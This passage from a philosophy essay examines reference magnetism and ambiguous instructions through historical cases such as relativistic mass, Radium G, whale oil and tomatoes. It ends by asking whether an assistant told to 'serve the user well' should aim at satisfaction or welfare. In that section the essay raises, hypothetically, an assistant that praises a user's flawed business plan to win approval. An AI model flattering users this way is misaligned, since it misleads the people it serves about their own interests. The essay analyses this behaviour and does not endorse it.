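It is doubtful that Newton's word "mass" fit relativistic mass and rest mass equally well. Newton also believed that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and McQueen points out that this is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass. Suppose two particles, each with a rest mass of 1 gram, fly apart in opposite directions at six tenths of the speed of light. Each has a relativistic mass of 1.25 grams, and the pair has a relativistic mass of 2.5 grams. The two rest masses add up to 2 grams, but the rest mass of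 the pair as a single object is 2.5 grams, because it includes the energy of their motion. Relativistic mass therefore makes Newton's beliefs about momentum and sums true, while rest mass makes only his belief about frames true. If we count these beliefs equally, relativistic mass fits better, and weak magnetism favours it. For "mass" to refer to rest mass, we'd need the intermediate version, on which naturalness can outweigh fit.

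Counting beliefs is a crude way to measure fit, and the count changes if we reinterpret other words too. Yang quotes the physicists Wheeler and Taylor, who trace the difference between Newton's formula for momentum and the relativistic one to time rather than mass. We can divide the distance a body covers by the time on a clock travelling with it, instead of the time on laboratory clocks. Rest mass multiplied by the resulting velocity is exactly the relativistic momentum. Newton didn't distinguish the two times either, so if we interpret his "velocity" this way, his beliefs about momentum and about frames are both true of rest mass.

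It is also unclear how much more natural rest mass is than relativistic mass, which is a body's energy divided by c² and hardly contrived. Relativistic mass depends on the frame, but so do energy and velocity. *Relativistic mass and modern physics* (2011) finds no reason to avoid the concept if it helps students understand relativity. Yang is less tolerant of it and cites a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against introducing any mass other than rest mass. But Yang accepts Field's conclusion that Newton's word "mass" was indeterminate, because both masses belong to one quantity, the energy-momentum four-vector. Relativistic mass is one of its components, and rest mass is its magnitude.

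Physicists now reserve "mass" for rest mass, and McQueen takes this as evidence that naturalness guides how they apply the word. It may be, but it tells us little about what Newton was talking about. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, complains of a three-decade campaign against relativistic mass. If the opposite campaign had succeeded and every textbook used "mass" for relativistic mass, we would presumably say, just as comfortably, that Newton had been talking about that all along. Physicists may well have preferred rest mass because it is more natural, but that would justify their choice without showing that "mass" already meant rest mass when Newton used it.

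McQueen's own work on mechanics contains another case in which naturalness does not single out one candidate. The problem is to say where a body is as a whole when its parts are in different places. McQueen considers one formula whose answer depends on where we start measuring, and rejects it as unnatural. For two equal particles at −1 and +1 on a line, it gives a joint position of 0, but if we renumber the line so that the particles are at 99 and 101, it gives about 141. The remaining candidates are the centre of mass, the average position of the parts, the position of the most central part and the position of the most massive part. McQueen thinks the last three are at least as natural as the centre of mass.

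Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, excludes gruesome candidates and still finds that rest mass and relativistic mass both satisfy the Newtonian definition of mass. According to Papineau, most scientific words have somewhat loose definitions, but this is harmless as long as every way of tightening a definition picks out the same thing. When a discovery shows that this isn't so, scientists have to refine the definition, and usually no way of refining it is objectively the right one. For example, people once thought that caloric and electricity were both fluids that flow between bodies, and later learned that neither is. We now say that electricity exists and caloric does not. Papineau suspects that such outcomes depend on whether the innovators wanted to be seen as continuing earlier work or breaking with it.

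### Is the end product of radium lead?

In 1913 chemists faced a choice of this kind and left a record of what they said about it. Schloeder (2025), in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, uses the case to argue that they made a decision about the word "lead" rather than a discovery.

Chemists had thought that each place in the periodic table belonged to a single element, a substance they could not separate any further. Frederick Soddy then reported that ten of the places contained over forty substances between them. Those sharing a place were chemically identical but had different atomic weights. One of them, Radium G, was what remained after radium had finished decaying. Chemists could not separate it from lead, but its calculated atomic weight was 206.0, while the official list gave 207.1 for lead.

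Soddy predicted in one paper that such end products should be "lead", and mentioned that Alexander Russell had told him a year before that radium's end product was a different element from lead, though inseparable from it. In another paper that year, Soddy wrote of forty "distinct elements". Chemists could also have stopped using "lead" as the name of an element, because it had turned out to name a mixture. Today we say that Radium G is lead-206, one of several isotopes of lead. They all have 82 protons but differ in their number of neutrons, which nobody had discovered when Soddy wrote.

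Schloeder found no sign in the publications of the time that chemists debated which way of speaking was correct. For about a decade they used both more or less interchangeably, until "isotopes of one element" became dominant, apparently because it was more convenient.

### Discovery or decision?

Many philosophers would say that Radium G was lead all along. According to the causal theory of reference, which Kripke outlined in the early 1970s, people introduce a word like "lead" by picking out a sample and giving the name to everything of that kind. Later speakers inherit the word from earlier ones. Whether something belongs to the kind depends on the sample's internal structure, which the people who introduced the word need not have known. On this theory, "lead" could refer to everything with 82 protons long before anyone had heard of protons.

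Any sample belongs to many kinds, so the theory has to explain why "that kind of thing" refers to one of them in particular. A lump of lead, for example, is also a lump of metal, and it contains certain isotopes. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". Some causal theorists solve it by adding a description, such as "that kind of soft, ductile metal". Reinikainen, whose 2024 article Schloeder discusses, argues that no description is necessary because the sample has a super-explanatory property, which explains many of its other properties and why they occur together. The molecular structure of water, for example, explains its boiling point, its freezing point and why so many things dissolve in it. When someone points at a cat and names its kind, being a cat, unlike being an animal, explains the whiskers and the hunting that they notice. For lead, the super-explanatory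 property would be the number of protons.

This proposal could do the job that Williams gives to naturalness, since it selects one of several real kinds. Schloeder replies that it doesn't matter how the theory selects a kind, because the history of chemistry is incompatible with any selection having taken place. The argument has four steps:

1. If it was already a fact whether Radium G was lead, chemists ought to have discovered this fact and not decided the matter.
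2. The chemists did what they ought to do as scientists.
3. If "lead" referred to everything with a particular inner constitution, it was already a fact whether Radium G was lead.
4. So if "lead" referred in that way, chemists discovered that Radium G is lead.

But according to Schloeder, chemists decided between the two phrasings. It is hard to think of any evidence that could have shown one of them to be the true one. If chemists had adopted Russell's, we would now credit Soddy with discovering that several elements can share a place in the periodic table. Schloeder concludes that "lead" did not refer in the way the causal theory says.

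A causal theorist can reply that "lead" did have a definite meaning, and that chemists ignored it because they cared more about a clear periodic table. Schloeder answers that chemists who adopted Russell's phrasing for such a reason would have turned a truth into a falsehood, and that redefining words to get rid of inconvenient facts is bad science.

This answer is not convincing. Redefining "lead" would not have removed any fact about the substance. Everyone agreed that Radium G was lighter than ordinary lead and chemically inseparable from it, and chemists could say so with either phrasing. A causal theorist can therefore reject the first step. Perhaps it was a fact that Radium G was lead, but that fact was partly about the word, which chemists were free to redefine. Schloeder considers a reply of this kind in a footnote and objects that it separates meaning from fact. But we accept that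 separation whenever a profession redefines one of its terms.

Reinikainen's proposal also helps explain why chemists found it convenient to talk about isotopes of one element. Nearly everything they wanted to know about lead depends on the number of protons. By the figures of 1913, Radium G was only about half a per cent lighter than ordinary lead, too small a difference to matter for pipes or roofs. So Soddy's phrasing arguably kept the old meaning, and Russell's would have changed it. The history doesn't refute this, but it does show that competent chemists who knew about the difference in weight accepted both ways of speaking, which would be surprising if the earlier use of "lead" had clearly favoured one.

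Joseph LaPorte had described a similar choice in biology in a 2003 book. In 1996 some biologists concluded that every common ancestor of mice and guinea pigs was also an ancestor of primates, and announced that the guinea pig was not a rodent. LaPorte argues that this was a choice about how to use the word "rodent" rather than a discovery about the animals people had always called rodents. Biologists could equally have counted primates as rodents, or denied that rodents were a group worth recognising, and the earlier use of the word made none of these choices right or wrong. Schloeder notes that taxonomists seem to have gone back to classifying guinea pigs as rodents. Biologists may therefore never have needed to choose, but LaPorte's argument only requires that the family tree could have been as those biologists described it in 1996.

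### Open texture

Schloeder takes these cases to confirm an idea that Friedrich Waismann put forward in 1945. Waismann held that we never define our words for things in the world completely enough to cover every possible case, and he called this feature open texture. He asked, for example, what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. The use of an open-textured word can be perfectly clear in every case anyone has met and still be undecided in a new one.

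Schloeder takes the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Until doctors learned to transfer embryos, the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Now they can be two different women. We could call either woman the mother, or both, or neither, and the word's earlier meaning doesn't settle which. Naturalness doesn't obviously help either, because genetic descent and pregnancy are both real biological relations. There may be strong legal or moral reasons for choosing one of the women, but these are reasons for a decision and don't show what the word meant before.

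Open texture is different from vagueness. "Rich" is vague because we can take money from a rich person one pound at a time without reaching a point where they clearly stop being rich. No such gradual series leads from mothers to women who aren't mothers. Even if Soddy had owned a machine that could confirm that every atom of a sample was chemically inseparable from lead, he would still have had to ask whether Radium G was lead. LaPorte regards his own examples as hidden vagueness. Schloeder objects that guinea pigs would then have to lie between clear rodents and clear non-rodents, whereas on the 1996 family tree the primates, which are clear non-rodents, lie between mice and guinea pigs. We can remove vagueness by drawing a line on a scale, but to settle who is the mother we have to choose between two criteria that used to give the same result.

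Schloeder also denies that Field's partial denotation can account for open texture. If "lead" had partially denoted each of the isotopes, "Radium G is lead" would have been neither true nor false. Schloeder regards this as one more fixed fact, which would have favoured dropping "lead" as the name of an element when the choice should have been left open. But it doesn't seem to favour that, because we can still extend a word to a new case that its old use didn't settle, as chemists did. A more serious limitation of Field's rule is that we can apply it only once we know the candidates. Nobody in Newton's time could have listed the two kinds of mass.

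### Instructions older than the distinction

People who write instructions, like Newton, may use a word before anyone has a reason to draw the distinction that later matters. Suppose a hospital rule from 1950 requires staff to tell the mother if her newborn has an inherited disease. Today one woman may have supplied the egg and another given birth. Asking the rule's writers which woman they meant would not help, since none of them had thought about the distinction. More careful drafting would not have helped either, because in 1950 "the woman who gave birth" and "the woman whose egg it was" would have seemed to describe the same person.

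A company that tells its assistant to serve users well has less excuse for the ambiguity, because people have distinguished pleasure from benefit since antiquity. Other instructions to AI systems may be written before anyone has drawn the distinctions they turn out to need. Suppose a user tells an assistant not to show a document to anyone else, and the assistant later becomes able to pass parts of its work to copies of itself. The user may never have considered whether a copy counts as "anyone else", and either answer would draw the line in a sensible place.

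Chemists could use both phrasings for ten years because the findings were the same either way, but the assistant has to either show the copy the document or not. It can sometimes avoid the choice by doing only what both readings permit, in this case by finishing the work itself. If it can't, it has to decide, as the chemists did, though they were deciding how to use their own word and the assistant would be deciding what somebody else's instruction requires.

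## Which kinds of ambiguity does naturalness leave open?

Most ambiguous instructions have readings that anyone can list in a minute, unlike the two kinds of mass, which nobody in Newton's time could have listed. Naturalness helps with some kinds of ambiguity more than others. The table gives an example of each of seven kinds, with the 2030 reading for comparison. "Fully" means that one reading is clearly more natural and nothing in usage supports the other. "Partly" means that one reading is more natural only in some cases of that kind, or only by some measures.

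| Kind of ambiguity | Instruction | Two readings | Does naturalness separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two senses of one word | "Photograph the bats in the shed" | The animals, or the sports equipment | Not at all |
| Levels of generality | "Keep that kind of animal off the sofa", said of a dalmatian | Dalmatians, or all dogs | Partly |
| Classifications that cut across each other | "Inspect all fish oil" | Oil from fish with gills, or oil from any sea creature | Partly |
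| A thing and its usual sign | "Keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees" | The air temperature, or the thermometer reading | Partly |
| Text and purpose | "No food in the library" | Anything edible, or anything that might dirty the books | Not at all |
| Unstated parameters | "Choose the timetable that saves passengers the most time" | The most in total, or the most on average | Not at all |
| Sentence structure | "Refund customers who paid by card and complained or cancelled" | Two ways of grouping "and" and "or" | Not at all |
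| Gerrymandered rival | "Serve the user well" | Satisfaction, or the 2030 reading | Fully |

Linguists would call only some of these cases ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* reserves the term for words and phrases with more than one meaning, and does not apply it to expressions that have a single meaning but leave something open. The table includes both because anyone carrying out the instruction has to choose in either case.

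### Senses and levels of generality

A customer who asks for a bat in a sports shop is not asking for the animal, even though biological kinds are usually supposed to be more natural than kinds of artefact. English speakers have established both uses of "bat", so the sports sense doesn't have to be the more natural one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two as separate words that sound alike. On that view, naturalness can help to explain why the word for the animal means bats and not bats-until-2030, but it can't determine which of the two words somebody has used. For simplicity, Lewis (1992), in *Meaning Without Use*, explicitly left ambiguity out of his account of how conventions give sentences their meanings.

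Levels of generality are harder to judge. Suppose a parent points at a dalmatian and says "Keep that kind of animal off the sofa". Lewis ranked silver things above metal things, presumably because pieces of silver have more in common than pieces of metal do. By that standard, dalmatians are a more natural class than dogs. But if we judge classes by the length of their definitions, and define a dalmatian as a dog with certain further features, dogs are the more natural class. The two standards can agree about silver and metal, since a definition that lists every metal is longer than a definition of silver. They disagree about dalmatians and dogs, so naturalness doesn't clearly favor either reading, although it still excludes a class made up of dalmatians and any poodle born on a Tuesday. A later section explains why people who see several examples often find the right level easily.

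An instruction can be general without being ambiguous. "Invite one of my aunts" doesn't specify which aunt, or even whether she is a sister of the speaker's mother or father, but "aunt" has one meaning that covers both, so any aunt will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder example. Somebody who orders filet mignon hasn't specified whether it should be cooked or raw. A diner who gets it raw will complain that they didn't mean that, while a butcher's customer will happily take it home. The words mean the same in both places, so there are no competing meanings to rank by naturalness, but the waiter still has to know that diners want their meat cooked.

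### Whales and tomatoes

Two classifications cut across each other when each puts together things that the other separates. For example, classifying animals by anatomy groups whales with cows rather than cod, while classifying them by where they live does the opposite.

In 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, a state law required inspection of all fish oil sold in New York, to protect the public from contaminated oil, with a penalty of $25 a barrel. James Maurice, an inspector, demanded the penalty from Samuel Judd, who had bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. Judd answered that whale oil was not fish oil.

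Judd's main witness was Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers didn't dispute the zoology but argued, according to Lateral's *When Whales Were Fish*, that courts should interpret a statute by "common and popular usage" and not by the opinions of naturalists. A leather dealer testified that he took "fish oil" to mean every kind of marine oil. But Mitchill said that people in business did distinguish whale oil from fish oil, and the two whalemen who testified disagreed about whether whales were fish.

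The jury found for Maurice after fifteen minutes. Judd asked for a new trial, and the judge, Richard Riker, waited for the outcome of a new fish oil bill. The new law limited inspection to oil from fish livers. Riker took this to confirm that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused a new trial.

If naturalness favoured either man, it favoured Judd. Anatomy turned out to group animals that have more in common than those grouped by where they live, though Najafi and Burnett (2007) point out in *Cutting the World at Its Joints*, an interview about Burnett's history of the trial, that sorting by habitat also makes sense. Linnaeus at first classed whales with fish because of how they live and swim, though he admitted that their lungs, breasts and live births suggested otherwise, and he later moved them to the mammals. After a dozen dissections, the surgeon John Hunter concluded that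 whales share nothing specifically with fish except living in water and the way they move through it. A defender of weak magnetism, on which naturalness breaks ties in usage, therefore has to say either that usage clearly favoured Maurice or that the jury got the meaning of "fish oil" wrong. The evidence about usage was mixed, so neither answer is obvious.

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court again decided against the more natural class. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a duty of ten per cent on imported vegetables and none on fruit. The Nix family had imported tomatoes from the West Indies, paid the duty under protest, and sued the collector of the port of New York to get it back, arguing that tomatoes were fruit. Their lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" as the part of a plant that contains the seed, and called two dealers, who testified that "fruit" and "vegetables"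 had no special meaning in the trade. The collector's lawyer replied with dictionary entries for peas, eggplants, cucumbers, squashes and peppers, presumably because people call them vegetables even though they contain seeds.

The court sided with the collector. In an opinion that a magazine reprinted as *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!* (2006), Justice Horace Gray accepted that tomatoes are fruit in botany. But "fruit" and "vegetable" had no special meaning in commerce, so the court had to give them their ordinary meanings. In ordinary speech, a vegetable is something people grow in kitchen gardens and eat with the main part of dinner, while fruit is generally for dessert. Gray compared the case to an earlier one in which an importer had tried to have beans classed as seeds. The court had replied that beans, like walnuts, were seeds to a botanist but not to anyone buying food.

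The part of a plant that contains its seeds is surely a more natural class than the things people eat before dessert, which depends on the customs of the table. But Gray was right about what the tariff meant, because ordinary usage was so clear. The intermediate version of magnetism can accommodate this if usage has enough weight, and the weak version can do so easily. The two sensible readings in *Nix v. Hedden* are therefore not tied, since one is more natural than the other, but that difference doesn't affect what the tariff meant.

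The more natural reading can also be plainly wrong. Najafi and Burnett report that American whalers of the 1820s and 1830s usually used the word "whale" only for species they could profit from. Finbacks are enormous whales by any zoologist's standard, but they were too big and fast to kill, so a whaler might write in his journal that he had seen lots of finbacks but no whales. If a captain of that period told the lookout to shout when he saw a whale, a lookout who shouted at every finback would have misunderstood him.

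Two nineteenth-century philosophers, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, used the question of whether a whale is a fish as a stock example. Whewell was content for whalers and scientists to go on using "fish" differently. Mill wanted them to converge on the categories that someone would form if they knew everything about the objects and had no particular interest in any of their features. Mill's standard is close to naturalness, but it concerns which categories people should aim for. The captain did have a particular interest in whales, and the lookout's job was to serve that interest.

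Other pairs of classifications group the same things differently, and neither is obviously more natural. Suppose a hospital tells a clerk to file each case with cases of similar diseases. Lung cancer resembles pneumonia in the organ it affects and bone cancer in how it develops. Doctors need both groupings, and each explains things the other doesn't. If the hospital has no established practice, neither usage nor naturalness determines where the clerk should file a lung cancer case.

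### Signs, purposes and unstated details

An instruction to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees could refer to the temperature of the air or to the thermometer reading, and somebody could satisfy the second interpretation by standing the thermometer in a bowl of lukewarm water. Naturalness helps somewhat in choosing between them. When air is at 20 degrees, its molecules have a particular average energy of motion. A thermometer can show 20 because of the air, the water or a stuck needle, and these situations share little besides the reading. The temperature is therefore more natural than the reading, even if everyone has so far checked the greenhouse by looking at the thermometer.

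Some signs are themselves natural properties. If a doctor asks a nurse to "deal with the fever", the doctor could mean bringing the temperature down or treating the infection. Having a high body temperature is a natural physical property, and being infected is not clearly a more natural one, so naturalness does not clearly favor either reading. The same question arises about satisfaction and welfare if a user's approval is a sign of being better off, as the next section discusses.

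Aristotle noticed that a single word can apply both to a thing and to its signs and causes. A person is healthy by being in good health, urine by being a sign of it, and a diet by producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "dogs are healthy pets", which can mean that dogs tend to be healthy or that they tend to improve their owners' health. Suppose somebody asks us to find their father a healthy pet. The second sense has a longer definition, because it adds a causal connection to the basic notion of health, so naturalness favours an animal in good health. This preference is weak, since nobody takes "a healthy diet" to mean a diet that is in good health. We would also drop it if we heard that the father's doctor had told him to walk more.

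When the text and the purpose of a rule differ, naturalness usually doesn't help us choose between them. The text of "No food in the library" bans a sealed tin of soup, which can't harm the books, but allows a leaking pen, which can. We could read the rule as banning things that are edible or things that are likely to stain paper. Both are real features of things, and neither reading contains an arbitrary exception. A later section covers such rules.

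Other instructions leave out a detail that whoever carries them out has to supply. Suppose a town asks for the bus timetable that saves passengers the most time. One timetable saves 6 minutes for each of 1,000 passengers, and another saves 20 minutes for each of 200. The first saves more in total (6,000 minutes against 4,000), but the second saves more per passenger. We can't decide which measure is more natural by asking which has the shorter definition, because each can be defined from the other. The average is the total divided by the number of passengers, and the total is the average multiplied by that number. The town also hasn't said whether to count only this year's passengers or those of the next decade, or whether delays to car drivers matter. Naturalness rules out arbitrary choices, such as counting only passengers born on a Monday, but leaves all the sensible options open.

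"Delete all the old drafts" has the same sort of gap, because the speaker might mean the drafts in one folder or those on the whole computer. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* discusses a related point from Williams about the word "everything". An interpretation can restrict what "everything" ranges over while leaving the meanings of all the predicates as natural as before. If eligibility depends only on the predicates, the restriction doesn't make the interpretation any less eligible. Sud leaves open whether the naturalness of the restricting property should count too.

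Suppose naturalness did determine which drafts an instruction to delete all old drafts covers. It would rule out a restriction to drafts in this folder until 2030 and those in another folder afterwards. But the most natural reading would have no restriction, since unrestricted "all" is among the basic logical words of the ideal language that Williams describes for Lewis. An assistant that followed naturalness would delete every old draft it could reach, including other people's. It is good that usage and context have more influence here than naturalness.

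### The same words in a different structure

The phrase "superfluous hair remover" can describe a product that removes superfluous hair, or a hair remover that nobody needs. The words have the same meanings in both readings but are grouped differently.

The refund instruction in the table works in the same way. Write C for paying by card, P for complaining and X for cancelling. The company may want to refund customers who satisfy

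(C and P) or X,

or those who satisfy

C and (P or X).

Someone who paid in cash and then cancelled gets a refund only if the company means (C and P) or X.

Williams's measure of eligibility adds up the scores of single words. Both groupings contain the same words with the same meanings, so the readings tie exactly, however much weight we give to naturalness. The tie holds however "card" and "complain" are defined. Unlike the tie between satisfaction and welfare, it doesn't depend on judging two different properties to be about equally natural.

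A defender of naturalness might answer that we should score the meaning of the whole instruction, because that is what the clerk has to act on. The two groupings still come out level. Each has two connectives if "or" is a basic word. If it isn't, we have to write them as

not (not (C and P) and not X) and

C and not (not P and not X),

which have five each. "Send every customer a discount code" gives a similar result. It can mean that each customer gets some code or other, or that there is one code which every customer gets, and the two differ only in the order of "every" and "a". There is no guarantee that all structural ambiguities come out even on this measure, but rearranging the same parts often leaves their number unchanged.

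Perhaps we could score the rules for combining words as well as the words. Lewis needed to do something like this in his 1992 paper, because almost all English sentences are too long for anyone to use, so usage can't settle their meanings directly. He proposes that usage settles the meanings of the sentences we do use, that these meanings determine rules of grammar, and that the rules supply the meanings of all the other sentences. But as with plus and quus, many sets of rules agree about the sentences we use. One set might add to ordinary English grammar a rule that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times means that God is great. Lewis calls such a grammar "bent" and the ordinary kind "straight", and holds that only straight rules count when we extend a language beyond the sentences we use.

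Williams suggests a way to include this in the score. If a theory of meaning consists of axioms, some for words and some for ways of combining them, we can add up the axioms' lengths in the ideal language. The cabbage rule is an extra axiom, so the bent grammar scores worse than the straight one.

But scoring the rules doesn't choose between the two refund readings. Ordinary English grammar allows both groupings, so both readings come from the same straight rules, and those rules get the same score whichever reading the company meant. Adding naturalness scores for logical words, as Sud recommends, doesn't help either, because both readings use the same "and" and the same "or".

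Scoring the rules would matter if the two readings came from rival grammars. Suppose a community had only just begun to combine "and" with "or", and nobody had yet used a sentence in which the grouping mattered. Its speakers could then group "and" first, as people do with multiplication before addition, or group "or" first. We could exclude a rule that groups "and" first only until 2030, because it is bent. But the rule that always groups "and" first and the rule that always groups "or" first are equally short and mirror each other. Lewis hoped that all straight grammars that agree on the used part of a language would agree everywhere, but he admitted that there was "no ironclad guarantee of this". This didn't alarm him, because the used part is large and varied. That seems reasonable for a whole language, but a set of company instructions is much smaller, and its author may never have had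 to combine "and" with "or" before.

In practice, readers often settle such ties without noticing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds". The grammar allows a reading in which the same person is in every accident, but nobody hears it that way because we know that people can't have accidents so often. The refund instruction is harder to settle because both policies are believable.

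### Vague instructions

Vague words, such as "rich", also leave an instruction with several meanings that are about equally natural. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, treats vagueness and ambiguity as two distinct kinds of uncertainty about interpretation, although people often discuss them together. A vague instruction needs a different remedy from an ambiguous one.

Suppose a manager says not to interview anyone who lives far from the office. "Far" might start anywhere between 30 and 60 kilometres. In steps of 100 metres that gives 301 possible boundaries, and it is hard to believe that any one of them marks a natural division. So naturalness leaves many more candidates here than it does for the refunds. But moving the boundary by one step changes the outcome only for the few applicants who live within those 100 metres. If the recruiter draws the line at 45 kilometres, it will be at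 most 15 kilometres from where the manager would have drawn it. An applicant who lives 46 kilometres away may be wrongly excluded, but the recruiter will have treated most applicants as the manager wanted.

"Far" also has two quite different readings, distance and travel time. An applicant may live 5 kilometres away, across an estuary, and need an hour and a half to get to work. Moving the boundary a little in either direction won't help the recruiter decide about this person. There is no halfway point between distance and travel time, and a formula that combined them would be a third reading, which the manager probably never considered.

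Some philosophers treat vagueness as similar to ambiguity, with a vague word having many meanings at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two on the grounds that both meanings of an ordinary ambiguous word definitely belong to it, whereas the many possible boundaries for a vague word are only acceptable ways of making it more precise. That seems right about "far", since English speakers don't learn 43.7 kilometres as one of its meanings.

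### Where naturalness does help

In every row of the table, naturalness removes far more candidates than it leaves. Suppose ten more customers ask for a refund under the refund instruction. Each can be either granted or refused one, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways of treating the ten that are consistent with everything the company has done so far. Most of these follow no pattern, such as refunding only the second, third and seventh customers, who have nothing relevant in common. Naturalness, or Shaw's everyday notion of going on in the same way, rules out nearly all of them and leaves a handful, including the two groupings of "and" and "or".

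Naturalness can also exclude a reading that has some support from facts about the speaker. Lewis considers the possibility that our brains contain a bent grammar, which gives strange meanings to sentences nobody uses. He thinks the straight rules would still give the right answers, since otherwise linguists who extend the ordinary rules to new sentences would be speculating about the secret workings of the brain. If he is right, an odd feature of the company's internal workings would not make the 2030 reading correct.

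Having only two groupings to consider also helps in practice. A clerk can ask the manager which one the company wants, or refund only the customers who qualify under both until somebody answers. With 1,024 candidates, the clerk could do neither. The manager couldn't go through them all, and no customer would qualify under every reading, since one of them refunds nobody.

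## Does serving the user mean satisfaction or welfare?

The two readings of "serve the user well" tie only if satisfaction and welfare are both fairly natural and neither is clearly more natural than the other.

Satisfied users share a state of mind that has typical causes, such as getting what they asked for, and typical effects, such as coming back the next day. The definition of satisfaction includes a time limit, "at the time or soon after", but unlike the date in the 2030 reading, this limit is vague and the same for every exchange.

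The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes welfare, or what is good for a person, from other kinds of value. Its example is a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Welfare also supports generalisations that hold in any year, such as that constant pain and loneliness make people worse off.

T. M. Scanlon has questioned whether welfare is a single thing. He thinks success in one's rational aims and good personal relationships both make a life better, but he doubts that any theory will explain what unites them. Saying that both are good for the person doesn't show that welfare is natural, because someone could equally say that grue things are united by being grue. Better evidence would be that the parts of welfare tend to occur together. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*,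 Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave British adults 23 questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The answers formed two groups, which they called emotional health and social health, with a correlation of 0.39. So people who do well on one tend to do well on the other, but there are many exceptions.

Satisfaction has a similar problem. The same researchers had people talk to AI models and then rate them on 100-point scales. The friendlier models scored 7.4 points higher than the colder ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable, but barely higher for being helpful. An assistant that aims for approval therefore has to know whether to seek approval of its company or of its help. Neither satisfaction nor welfare is perfectly unified, but both are far more unified than the mixture in the 2030 reading.

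### Is one of them more natural?

Satisfaction is arguably the more natural reading because it is simpler. It occurs in one mind at one time, while welfare may depend on a whole life and on facts outside the mind. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing they are connected to it. Many people think life on the machine would be worse than it feels. If they are right, a definition of welfare has to mention more than states of mind, and will probably be longer than a definition of satisfaction.

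Whether satisfaction is simpler than welfare depends on what welfare is. If welfare is just the balance of pleasure over pain, it may well be the simpler of the two, since even a mouse can feel pleasure, but a user has to have some idea of what an assistant did to approve of it.

The opposite argument is that welfare is more natural because it explains why satisfaction matters. We would hardly care whether users approved of an assistant if their approval had nothing to do with how their lives went. That may be true, but a category can explain why something matters even if its members aren't very similar. Arsenic in a well matters because arsenic is a poison, but arsenic, a chemical element, is a more natural category than poison, which covers substances with little in common besides the harm they do.

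A better version of this argument compares approval to the reading on the greenhouse thermometer, which is less natural than the temperature because it can have unrelated causes. Users also approve for very different reasons. One may approve because the assistant gave the right train time, and another because it called a bad business plan brilliant. But both users share a state of mind that has its own effects, since it makes them likely to return and to recommend the assistant. In this respect approval is more like a fever, which is natural in its own right.

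Satisfaction is probably better for predicting what users will do next, and welfare for explaining what is worth doing for them. Neither seems likely to score clearly higher than the other in the scoring model used earlier.

### Six things an assistant could aim at

Serving the user could also mean something other than satisfaction or welfare. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether an artificial agent should do what a person intends or what is good for that person, and distinguishes six possible targets for alignment.

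| Target | The agent does what ... | A difficulty that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I instruct it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | I intend it to do | I may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour reveals I prefer | I may be addicted, or have learnt to expect little |
| Informed preferences | I would want if I were rational and informed | I could still want to harm myself or others |
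| Interest or well-being | is best for me, objectively speaking | Stealing may be in my interest |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Suppose the user with the bad business plan types "What do you think of my plan?" The instruction is only to give an opinion. The user may intend to get encouragement before a meeting with the bank. An assistant that goes by revealed preferences will praise the plan if the user has always reacted well to praise and badly to criticism. An informed version of the user would want to hear about the flaw, and hearing about it is in the user's interest. An assistant that follows values would probably mention the flaw too, and might also consider the relatives who are lending the money.

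The list doesn't include satisfaction. Revealed preferences are the closest item, but people can approve of an answer they would never have chosen, or keep using an app they no longer enjoy. Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour because, as Gabriel notes, many different goals would make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem computer scientists call degeneracy. Lewis makes the more general argument that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants.

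*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats Gabriel's list and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because people click on things that don't benefit them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that an AI system can help produce the preferences it then satisfies. If an assistant gets a user into the habit of seeking reassurance every night, and then provides it, the user may be fully satisfied but no better off than before.

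Gabriel favours moral principles that combine several targets, for instance by letting people direct an agent as they wish unless this harms others. This may be the best way to design an assistant, but it doesn't show what the company's instruction means. Someone can believe assistants ought to promote people's interests and still think this company told its assistant to please them.

### What counts as welfare?

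If the company says it meant welfare, the assistant has to know what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. Since Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, they have usually distinguished three kinds of theory. According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, and according to desire theories, it is getting what one wants. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

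On all three theories of welfare, the assistant should probably warn the user about the business plan, since losing one's savings is painful, unwanted and bad for most things on anyone's list of goods. The theories can have different implications when a dying man asks whether the novel he has worked on all his life is any good. It isn't, and he will never show it to anyone else. On hedonism, as on the satisfaction reading, the assistant should praise it. On a desire theory, praise doesn't give him what he wants most, which is to have written a good novel, and if he also wants to know the truth, the assistant should tell him. On a list theory that includes knowledge, the assistant has some reason to tell him the truth even if he doesn't want it. Choosing welfare over satisfaction therefore doesn't settle what the assistant should tell him, although it does settle the case of the business plan.

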